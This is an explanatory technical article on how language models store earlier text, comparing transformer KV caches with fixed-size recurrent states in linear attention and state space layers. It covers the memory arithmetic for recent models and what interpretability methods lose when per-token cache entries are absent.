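# Inference memory and fixed-state language models: why laboratories adopt them and what interpretability loses

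## How language models keep earlier text: growing caches and fixed-size states

Inference memory is the information a language model keeps about earlier text while it generates the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Most large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 whose attention layers keep a separate record for every earlier token, so their memory grows with the text. Other designs, including linear attention and state space models, compress everything the model has processed into a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each token. A transformer's records take up a lot of memory when it processes long documents or writes out long reasoning, and several of the largest open models now use recurrent states in most of their layers.

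The change also affects interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, because many of its methods depend on having a separate record for each word. With these records, a researcher can look up how heavily a model drew on one earlier word, block the model from using that word, or replace its record with one from another text. A recurrent state has no separate entry for each word, because it stores all the words in the same numbers.

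### Queries, keys, values and the cache

A model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A transformer does most of its arithmetic on each position separately, and information moves between positions only in attention. An attention layer multiplies the vector at position t by three matrices learned in training to produce three shorter vectors, called the query qₜ, the key kₜ and the value vₜ.

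The layer compares the query at position t with the key at every position up to t by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It then applies the softmax: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d)

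Here d is the length of a key, and both sums run from position 1 to position t. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. In full attention, every token can draw on every earlier one.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text never changes them. Serving software therefore computes them once and stores them in the KV cache, which holds one entry per token in every attention layer. It doesn't store the token's query, because the model uses it for only one step. Discarding entries is risky because a later query may match any earlier token.

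*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides the handling of a request into two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes many positions of the prompt at once, and each attention layer writes the prompt's keys and values into the cache. Decoding then produces the answer one token at a time. At each step, the layer compares the newest query with all the cached keys, sums the cached values, and appends one new key and one new value. After a prompt of P tokens and an answer of T tokens, the cache holds P + T positions, but the decoding steps have together read cached positions PT + T(T−1)/2 times. Storage grows in proportion to the text, while total reading grows with the square of the answer's length. Prefill mostly keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy, while decoding spends much of its time fetching the cache from memory.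 For one long prompt in a large model, the cache can reach tens of gigabytes.

### Linear attention

The softmax is what forces the layer to keep every key and value. Because it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, the layer can compute no part of the sum before it has the query. Without the softmax, the weight is simply the dot product:

oₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each term in this sum can take another form:

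(qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ = vᵢ (kᵢᵀqₜ) = (kᵢvᵢᵀ)ᵀqₜ

The product kᵢvᵢᵀ is a matrix. Its entry in row a and column b is component a of the key times component b of the value, and no query appears in it. The layer can therefore add this matrix to a running total as soon as token i arrives, and then discard the key and the value:

Sₜ = Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ, and oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

S has one row per key component and one column per value component, however long the text is. In Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each head of the linear layers keeps a 128-by-128 matrix, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* in the engineering newsletter codepointer.

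Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, derived this layer in a slightly more general form. They passed queries and keys through a function φ that keeps the scores positive, and they divided by a second running sum so that the weights still summed to one. The formulas below leave out both φ and this second sum. They also noted that matching the softmax exactly would need a φ with infinitely many components. Linear attention therefore gives different outputs from softmax attention. The RNNs in the title are recurrent neural networks, an older family of models that carry a state from one step to the next. A linear attention layer belongs to that family, with S as its state.

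The drawback of a fixed-size state S is that it doesn't keep stored values separate. A query retrieves all of them at once, each scaled by how well its key matches the query. A value can be retrieved without interference only if its key is perpendicular to all the others, and a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that once a text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions, the layer may be over capacity, and retrieved values start to mix. This can impair associative recall, the ability to return the value that went with a given key earlier in the text. Much of the later work on these layers concerns better ways to update S.

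### Five update rules

Step by step, the plain sum is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

This rule never removes anything. Mamba-2 adds a decay:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The layer computes αₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. Values below 1 make older writes fade, and a token that starts a new subject can push αₜ towards zero and clear the state.

Mamba-2 comes from a different tradition, state space models (SSMs). An SSM updates a hidden state h according to hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and outputs yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ. Albert Gu and Tri Dao built the first Mamba on earlier SSMs and let the coefficients depend on the input, so that the layer could retain or ignore a token based on its content. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) then showed how closely SSMs and variants of attention are related, and used that relationship to design Mamba-2. If a single decay number replaces the matrix A, the SSM equation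 becomes linear attention with decay, with B as the key, x as the value and C as the query.

A single decay number treats all the contents of the state alike. To forget one outdated association, the layer has to weaken every other one by the same factor, as Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, objected. The delta rule is more selective. It goes back to a 1960 method by Widrow and Hoff for correcting errors in simple networks, and Schlag and colleagues brought it to linear attention. Before it writes, the layer reads what the state currently returns for the new key, and it stores only the difference between that and the new value:

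Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and βₜ is a write strength between 0 and 1 that the layer also computes from the token. If the key has length one, a strength of 1 replaces whatever that key retrieved before, and a strength of 0 leaves the state unchanged. The formula is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Sᵀkₜ − vₜ‖², so the layer in effect trains a small memory while it processes the text. Yang and colleagues argue that the layer edits only one association at a time and cannot quickly clear a state full of irrelevant material.

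Their own layer, Gated DeltaNet, uses both devices:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

This combination, called the gated delta rule, reduces to the delta rule when αₜ is 1 and erases the state when αₜ is near 0.

Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced at Moonshot AI, has a finer decay. In place of one number per head it has one for each key component, on the diagonal of a matrix Dₜ:

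Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)DₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Each row of S now has its own retention rate, so one row can keep its contents through a whole document while another loses them within a few tokens. The order of decay and erasure also matters now, because multiplying by a diagonal matrix, unlike multiplying by a single number, generally gives a different result before the erasing step than after it. Kimi Delta Attention decays the state first, then erases from what is left. If all the entries of Dₜ are equal, the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet.

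In all the delta variants above, the same βₜ sets both how much old content the layer removes and how much new content it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026), whose notation the formulas here follow, gives each operation its own set of gates.

Graphics processors are better suited to large matrix products than to long chains of small updates. During training and prefill, implementations therefore split the text into blocks, pass the state from one block to the next, and use matrix products within each block to get the same result as updating the state token by token. According to codepointer, Kimi K3's software uses blocks of 16 tokens. Such code never writes out most of the intermediate states, so a researcher who wants the state after every token needs a slower or modified implementation.

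### The rules on three keys

A small example shows the differences. Each value is a single number and each key has two components, so the state shrinks to a vector with two components. The layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0), 7 under (0, 1) and 10 under (0.6, 0.8). All three keys have length one. The first two are perpendicular, and the third overlaps with both.

After two tokens the state is (5, 7), and each key returns its own value exactly. For the third token, the plain sum adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), which gives (11, 15). The third key now returns 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × 15 = 18.6 instead of 10. The extra 8.6 comes from the first two tokens, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6.

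Under the delta rule with strength 1 and no decay, the layer first reads the state with the third key and gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6. This is 1.4 short of the target of 10, so the layer adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12), and the state becomes (5.84, 8.12). The third key now returns exactly 10, but the first two return 5.84 and 8.12 instead of 5 and 7. The correction changes each older association in proportion to the overlap between its key and the third key.

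The table also includes the rules with decay. In those rows, the decay acts only when the third token arrives, and the write strength is 1 for every rule that has one.

| Rule | Decay at third token | First key (stored 5) | Second key (stored 7) | Third key (stored 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | none | 11 | 15 | 18.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| Delta rule | none | 5.84 | 8.12 | 10 |
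| Gated DeltaNet | 0.5 | 5.92 | 8.06 | 10 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1 and 0.5 | 7.52 | 6.86 | 10 |

In the Gated DeltaNet row, more than half of the answer for the first key, 5.92, comes from the third token. The layer stored 5 for that key, but decay had already cut this to 2.5, and the third token added the other 3.42. An answer can therefore be close to the stored value even when most of it comes from a later entry.

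Softmax attention over a cache does better on the same three pairs because a model can make its attention more selective by lengthening its queries. If each query is 20 times as long as the key it should match, and the division by √d is left out, the layer returns 5.00, 7.05 and 9.94. Longer queries don't help a linear layer, because they multiply every answer by 20 without separating the stored values any better.

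Different texts can also produce the same state. The delta rule ended at (5.84, 8.12) after three tokens, but a text of only two tokens, with 5.84 under the first key and 8.12 under the second, would have produced the same state. Every later read would also be the same, so nobody could tell from the state alone whether there had been a third token. A KV cache would hold three entries for the first text and two for the second.

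### Hybrid models and sparse attention

Few laboratories rely on recurrent states alone. A hybrid model combines many recurrent-state layers with a smaller number of attention layers, which keep a KV cache and can go back to individual tokens. An overview by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as twelve identical groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Kimi K3 has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. A hybrid's cache still grows with the text, but only the attention layers add to it. Sparse attention, a separate approach, keeps an entry for each token but reads only a selected few at each step, which saves computation and memory traffic without merging the entries. Katharopoulos and colleagues discuss an early example, a 2019 scheme by Child and colleagues that computes only part of the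 table of attention weights.

### What researchers do with per-token entries

Probing is one of two broad kinds of method in interpretability research. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a model's internal vectors. They record these vectors for many labelled texts, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the vectors, but the model may not use it.

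A causal intervention tests whether a model uses an internal quantity. The researcher changes, removes or transplants that quantity and measures how the output changes. The most common version is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some of the internal values in one run with values saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the second prompt but replaces the internal vector at one layer and position with the corresponding vector from the first. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that vector carried the information that separates the two.

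Researchers can apply both methods to a recurrent state, without a KV cache. A cache also lets them locate each token's entry, and three routine techniques depend on this.

The simplest way to see which earlier text a model is drawing on is to read its attention weights. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used them to study two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which answer some questions better when meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, separates the question from the answer. On questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72%. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, and the dots received 13–18%, depending on how many there were. The dots in turn attended to the question,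 which suggested that information passed from the question to the dots and then to the answer. A linear-attention layer never computes such shares, although researchers can reconstruct a comparable table by unrolling the recurrence.

An attention weight shows that one position received information from another, but not whether the information made a difference. Attention knockout tests this by blocking the connection. The researcher sets the score between one query and one key to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero and leaves every other score unchanged. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied it to about 1,200 factual prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They stopped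 the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. They concluded from this order that the model brings the relation to the last position first, and then the subject. *Back to the Question* (2026) applied the technique to models that process images, to test which routes carry the influence of a distracting picture into the answer.

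The third technique swaps cache entries between runs. Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that shared the number to add but differed in the fact to recall. They copied only the dots' entries from the run of one question, the donor, into the run of the other. With 100 dots, the donor question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidate next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The effect is partial, but it shows that the dots' entries contain information specific to their question.

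A swap can also be limited to the cached entries from a single position. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a small edit inside the network just before the answer changed how a model completed a number, although the first digit, 1, stayed the same. Swapping only the cached entries from that position, across six layers, reproduced the altered continuation exactly. Swapping the values alone produced about 54% of the shift, and swapping the keys alone produced about 14%. Either swap can also alter the queries and processing in later layers, so the two figures do not separate what the position contributed from how strongly later tokens attended to it.

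The dots also show a limit of these methods. Each entry belongs to a position, but it contains whatever the lower layers have gathered there, which can come mostly from other words. Swapping a dot's entry replaces an intermediate result of the computation, to which the dot itself contributes almost nothing. With per-token entries, researchers can find where the model keeps something, but they still have to work out what it is.

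Experimenters can also transplant a recurrent state between models, but less precisely than a cache. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, moved stored context between a base model and a copy they had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task). Moving the stored prompt was often enough to transfer a habit such as always answering in German. They also extended the transplant token by token and found that a few positions, such as the last token of the prompt, accounted for most of the shift. The broad pattern also held in one of their three models, Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid in which 24 of 32 layers use the gated delta rule. In those layers, however, they transplanted the state after a given number of tokens, which combines the effects of all those tokens. An experimenter can compare the state before and after the fortieth token, but cannot extract that token's contribution from the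 state after a thousand more tokens.

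## What the cache costs: memory arithmetic and serving measurements

The size of a KV cache is the product of five numbers:

cache size = attention layers × numbers stored per token in each layer × bytes per number × tokens per request × simultaneous requests

*How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), an engineering post from the software company three.dev, uses Llama 1 65B, a transformer that Meta released in 2023, as one example. The model has 80 layers with 64 heads each. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so each layer stores 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes 80 × 16,384 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes. A single request of a million tokens would need 2.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 33 H100s, common data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes each.

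### Why memory traffic limits decoding

To generate one token, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the request's cache from memory. It does little arithmetic with this data. For example, in a cache like Llama 1's, each component of a key is used in only one multiplication per token. Generating a token therefore takes about as long as fetching the data.

Serving software spreads the cost of fetching the weights by decoding many requests together in a batch, so that one fetch serves all of them. Each request has its own text, however, and so its own cache to read. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KV4-RL*, approximate the memory traffic per generated token as

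W/B + κℓ

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, B the number of requests in the batch, κ the cache bytes per token of text, and ℓ the average length of the texts so far.

A model with 16 GB of weights and 150,000 bytes of cache per token needs 1.5 GB of cache for a request that has reached 10,000 tokens. If that request runs alone, each new token requires 17.5 GB of memory traffic, and the cache accounts for 9% of it. In a batch of 64 such requests, each request's share of the weight traffic falls to 0.25 GB, so its total falls to 1.75 GB, and the cache accounts for 86%. The 64 caches also occupy 96 GB, which is more memory than an H100 has. A large cache therefore slows each step and limits how many requests can share the weights.

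### Kimi K3 worked through

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the same 69 recurrent and 24 full-attention layers mentioned earlier (93 in total), along with 96 heads and a context of 1,048,576 tokens. These figures match the values from the model's configuration file in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Full attention is used in every fourth layer from 4 to 92, plus layer 93. The file also includes sizes missing from the card, which codepointer used to calculate the model's memory.

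A Kimi Delta Attention layer holds 96 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, which take 3 MiB at two bytes per number (one MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). It also stores the recent inputs to three short filters, which mix each token's query, key and value with those of the three tokens before it. These inputs take another 216 KiB. The total over 69 layers is 232,316,928 bytes, or about 222 MiB. Each request needs this much memory regardless of the length of its text.

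The 24 full-attention layers use multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values for each head. The vector has 512 + 64 = 576 numbers, so these layers add 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token. If all 93 layers used this attention, the model would have no fixed part and would add 93 × 576 × 2 = 107,136 bytes per token.

The table compares the two designs. The last two columns show how many requests of each length would fit in 100 GB of free memory.

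| Tokens | Hybrid | All attention | All attention ÷ hybrid | Requests, hybrid | Requests, all attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 260 MB | 107 MB | 0.41 | 384 | 933 |
| 3,000 | 315 MB | 321 MB | 1.02 | 317 | 311 |
| 10,000 | 509 MB | 1,071 MB | 2.11 | 196 | 93 |
| 100,000 | 2,997 MB | 10,714 MB | 3.57 | 33 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 27,880 MB | 107,136 MB | 3.84 | 3 | 0 |

The 69 recurrent layers replace attention layers that would have added 79,488 bytes per token. The hybrid therefore breaks even at 232,316,928 / 79,488, or about 2,923 tokens, and uses more memory than the all-attention version on shorter texts. On long texts the fixed part becomes negligible, and the ratio of all-attention memory to hybrid memory approaches 93/24, or 3.875. It cannot exceed that because the 24 remaining attention layers still store an entry for every token.

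The break-even point depends on how many bytes an operator uses to store each number in the fixed part. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post about the serving software SGLang, each 128-by-128 matrix takes 64 KB, or four bytes per number instead of two. The fixed part then grows to about 449 MB, and the break-even point moves to about 5,650 tokens.

Splitting the model across several GPUs has the opposite effect. With eight GPUs in the usual arrangement, SGLang divides the recurrent matrices by head, which puts about 54 MB on each GPU. It can't divide the attention cache this way, because all heads share the compressed vector, so every GPU keeps a full copy. Recurrent memory per GPU therefore falls to an eighth while attention memory stays the same, and the hybrid breaks even at only about 700 tokens. SGLang's *Kimi K3* describes how to avoid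 the copies by having each GPU store the entries of every eighth token. This raised the eight GPUs' total capacity from about 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million. It also brings the break-even point back to about 5,650 tokens, since both kinds of memory are now split eight ways.

Moonshot has claimed a larger speedup, up to 6.3 times faster decoding at a million tokens, which SemiAnalysis traces to the company's account on X. Reduced memory traffic can explain at most a 3.8-fold speedup. A cache 3.8 times smaller cuts κℓ by that factor and makes room for a batch 3.8 times larger, which cuts W/B by the same factor. The rest would have to come from more efficient use of the hardware or from a different baseline.

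### Long rollouts

Reinforcement learning requires a lot of decoding. The model writes several answers to each of many problems, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each complete answer is called a rollout, and a reasoning model's rollouts can be tens of thousands of tokens long.

In five 2026 studies, rollouts took between about half and 70% of training time. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training algorithms with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 64% over the first 20 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model. In *TAILROLL* (2026), with a 14-billion-parameter model and answers of up to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, or 62%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% for the same maximum length and identifies repeated loading of weights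 and caches as the main limit on speed. Park and colleagues measured the lowest share, 47%, with a schedule that already kept the GPUs busier. All five studies propose ways to speed up rollouts, so the researchers had a reason to choose settings in which rollouts are slow. The models of known size are also far smaller than Kimi K3.

A few long answers account for much of this time. In one training step in *EfficientRollout*, half the answers were complete after 13 seconds and 99% after 30, but the last one took about 88. For almost two thirds of the rollout phase, at most 1% of the answers were still running and most of the hardware's capacity was idle.

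A trainer can fill idle capacity by starting new answers as soon as others finish and carrying unfinished ones over to the next training step. Suppose four answers run side by side, three of 1,000 tokens and one of 5,000. If the trainer waits for all of them, the batch takes 5,000 decoding steps. If it refills every free place immediately, the same 8,000 tokens take up only 2,000 steps' worth of capacity. The total amount of cache read stays the same, so each decoding step reads 2.5 times as much on average. Park and colleagues proved that, in general, ideal refilling increases the average cache held per step by a factor of the expected length of the longest answer in a batch divided by the expected length of a single answer.

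They then measured the effect while training a model with 4 billion parameters. Refilling made the average batch 8.3 times larger and the average cache in memory 7.8 times larger. Each step took 4.5 times as long, but throughput still rose by a factor of 1.83. Late in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, whose answers were longer, refilling gave only 0.98 times the throughput of waiting. The caches had filled the memory set aside for them, so the software could not start more answers, and each step had also become slower. *Seer* (2025), a rollout system that addresses the same trade-off between batch size and cache memory, keeps caches in a pool shared across machines so that an answer can move to another machine without its cache being recomputed.

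These shares of training time don't isolate the effect of the cache, since rollouts also involve reading weights and waiting for the longest answers. Park and colleagues came closer to isolating it by replaying the same decoding steps with different parts of the model stored at lower precision. Storing the cache in 4 bits per number instead of 16 made the steps 1.53 times faster early in training and 1.86 times faster late in training. Compressing the weights instead left the speed about the same or reduced it. This is good evidence that reading the cache had become the most time-consuming part of decoding in their setting, although the result also depends on how well each version of the software is written.

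Over the 8-billion-parameter model's full training run, their improved 4-bit cache made rollouts 1.80 times faster and training as a whole 1.27 times faster. The second figure is lower because the cache sped up only the rollouts, which had taken 47% of training time. Even instant rollouts would have made training only 1.9 times faster.

None of these experiments replaced attention with recurrent layers, but the Kimi K3 arithmetic suggests how much memory that would save. At 16,384 tokens, the maximum answer length in Park and colleagues' runs, the hybrid needs 685 MB per answer and the all-attention version needs 1,755 MB. With the hybrid, the same memory would therefore hold about 2.6 times as many answers.

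The Chinese company MiniMax argued for a hybrid because it saves arithmetic, rather than because it saves memory. Its reasoning model, presented in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), has one softmax attention layer after every seven linear attention layers. It needs less than 50% of the arithmetic operations of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with softmax attention in every layer, to generate 64,000 tokens, and about 25% to generate 100,000. The advantage grows with length because the work per token stays constant in a linear layer but keeps increasing in a softmax layer. These are theoretical operation counts, and the two models differ in other ways, so the figures don't measure what switching to linear attention would save in an otherwise identical model.

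MiniMax says that rollout computation and delay are often the main bottlenecks in reinforcement learning. M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 GPUs, at a rental cost of about $535,000. In a seminar summary from MiniMax (2025), Akim Tsvigun, an engineer at the cloud company Nebius, reports that M1 cut the wait for the first token from 60 seconds to 4–5 seconds on inputs of 100,000 tokens. That gain comes from prefill, so it is weak evidence about the size of the cache during decoding.

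### Smaller caches that keep their entries

A developer can also reduce the other factors in the formula while keeping an entry for each token or small group of tokens. Higher memory prices are a reason to try. According to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 31 KV Cache Meets Memory Wall* (2026), memory buyers were signing contracts in 2026 at many times the previous year's prices. The report links the demand for memory to KV caches but not to any particular model design.

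three.dev's figures show how far such reductions have gone. The post counts in units of 1,024, so Llama 1's total appears as 2.5 TB instead of 2.6.

| Model | Main change | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | separate keys and values for every head | 2.5 TB |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | groups of heads share keys and values | 320 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | one compressed vector per token | 68.6 GB |
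| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 8-bit numbers | 46.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | fewer entries than tokens | 3.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | layers share entries, 4-bit numbers | 0.89 GB |

When heads share keys and values, as in Llama 2, each head still computes its own query but reads the same entries as its neighbours. Latent compression saves more memory. An attention layer in Kimi K3 would store 49,152 bytes per token if each of its 96 heads had a separate key and value, but the compressed vector takes 1,152 bytes, about 43 times less. Most of the memory reduction in Kimi K3's attention therefore comes from latent compression, which still keeps one entry per token. The recurrent layers reduce memory by a further factor of at most 3.9.

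Sliding windows reduce the number of tokens that a layer stores. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) describes MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has 70 layers. Ten use full attention, and the other 60 keep only the latest 128 tokens. On long texts the cache approaches one seventh (10/70) of the size it would be if every layer used full attention, a larger reduction than Kimi K3 gets from its recurrent layers. A window also needs no large fixed allocation of memory, so a windowed layer never needs more memory than a full one. But it discards older entries completely, so only the ten full-attention layers can look up a token from further back. Xiaomi notes that the gains are marginal on short texts, where overhead unrelated to the cache dominates.

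Lower cache precision can affect what a model learns. When Park and colleagues generated rollouts with a plain 4-bit cache, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.24 percentage points lower on a mathematics test than one trained with a 16-bit cache. They recovered most of the loss by also keeping 8-bit copies of the first 16 positions and the latest 128, which raised the score to 87.7%, compared with 88.2% for the 16-bit cache. They ran each version once, so differences of half a point mean little.

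DeepSeek-V4 merges neighbouring tokens into shared cache entries. At a million tokens, the caches of its two versions, Pro and Flash, are 10% and 7% of the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. The successor to Flash combines nearly all of these methods. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives the size of the part of its cache that grows with the text as 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens.

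The model's published settings reproduce this number. Only four of its 40 layers write entries that cover the whole text. Three of them, in the lower half, store one entry for every two tokens, and one in the upper half stores an entry for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry consists of 512 numbers at four bits each, or 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scaling factors. Each also has a search key of 128 numbers, which takes 68 bytes including its own scaling factors. The total is 2.5 × (256 + 32 + 68) = 890 bytes per token. Another 34 layers reuse these entries with their own queries. Every layer also keeps a window of the latest 128 tokens, but together these windows take only about 3 MB.

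At each step, a layer with access to the whole text reads at most 512 of the shared entries. It either selects them itself using the search keys or reuses an earlier layer's selection. This sparse attention limits the arithmetic as well as the memory traffic. According to DeepSeek, extending the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the operations per generated token by only a quarter.

Such a cache is less convenient for interpretability research than Llama 1's. Each entry in the lower half covers two tokens, and replacing an entry changes what several layers read. In the upper half, all 20 layers share a single set of entries, so editing the cache there cannot show which layer used a token. Researchers can still find the entry for a given token or pair and delete it or replace it with one from another text.

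### Whether cost alone forces a fixed state

At a million tokens, Kimi K3 needs about 27.9 GB of memory per request and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about 0.9 GB, even though only Kimi K3 has recurrent layers. At two bytes per number, Kimi K3's fixed states alone take as much memory as 261,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek reports that its model performs about as well as Kimi K3 on reasoning tests with far fewer parameters. A strong model can therefore handle a million tokens with little memory and no recurrent state. This comparison doesn't show which kind of layer is better, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else.

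The best memory argument for fixed states concerns still longer texts. A version of Kimi K3 with recurrent layers throughout would hold about 313 MB, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache reaches that size at about 352,000 tokens. Beyond that length, the purely recurrent model would need less memory, by a margin that grows with each token. Kimi K3 doesn't have this advantage, because its 24 attention layers add 31 times as many bytes per token as DeepSeek's whole model. A hybrid could compress its attention layers more heavily, which would multiply the savings from its recurrent layers. DeepSeek's own list of ways to shrink a cache includes replacing some layers with more efficient ones.

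Memory use therefore explains why laboratories had to move away from caches like Llama 1's, but it doesn't by itself explain why some of them chose a fixed state. Kimi K3 appeared two months before DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so Moonshot could not have considered the DeepSeek model's results when choosing K3's design.

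## What laboratories released and the reasons they gave

Laboratories that wanted cheaper long contexts had several designs available, and some laboratories changed designs more than once. Models that mix recurrent layers with attention date from at least 2024, when the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, reports that Jamba had about seven Mamba layers for each full-attention layer. In January 2025, *MiniMax-01* (2025) still described the use of recurrent layers in commercial-scale models as limited. The table lists some later releases and shows the layer ratio where no layer count is given.

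| Release | Model (developer) | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | MiniMax-01 (MiniMax) | 70 lightning attention | 10 full |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 full |
| October 2025 | Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 full |
| October 2025 | Granite 4.0 (IBM) | Mamba-2, ratio 9 | ratio 1 |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 full |
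| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 full |
| February 2026 | MiniCPM-SALA (OpenBMB) | lightning attention, ratio 3 | sparse, ratio 1 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 full |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet, ratio 3 | sparse, ratio 1 |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash (Zhipu AI) | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 sparse |

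### MiniMax: linear, full, then sparse attention

MiniMax wanted a model that matched the leading commercial ones but accepted about ten times as much text. Most of its layers use lightning attention, a form of linear attention. The company chose the model's size, 456 billion parameters, so that one machine with eight GPUs and 640 GB of memory could handle more than a million tokens with 8-bit quantization. That target practically required a hybrid of linear and softmax attention. At one byte each, the weights take 456 GB, leaving 184 GB. With the settings in *MiniMax-01*, the cache for a million tokens, at two bytes per number, takes about 41 GB for ten softmax layers but would have taken about 328 GB for 80.

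MiniMax arrived at the seven-to-one ratio after failing to do without softmax attention. Li Na (李娜, 2026) recounts the attempt in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, a history of these designs for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. Zhong Yiran, who led the design, had worked on linear attention since 2021 and was looking for a company willing to try it with hundreds of billions of parameters. He recalled being almost 99% certain of success, and guessed that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, put the odds at about half. The project would take more than 80% of the company's research and development resources. A purely linear model with about 15 billion parameters performed nearly as well as a transformer, but larger ones had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts, so the team put some softmax layers back. Zhong later described the hybrid as a fallback. The team ran about 3,700 pre-training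 experiments before starting on the full-size model.

MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model released in June 2025, kept this layout. M2, which followed in October, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, MiniMax's head of pre-training, explained why in the blog post *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

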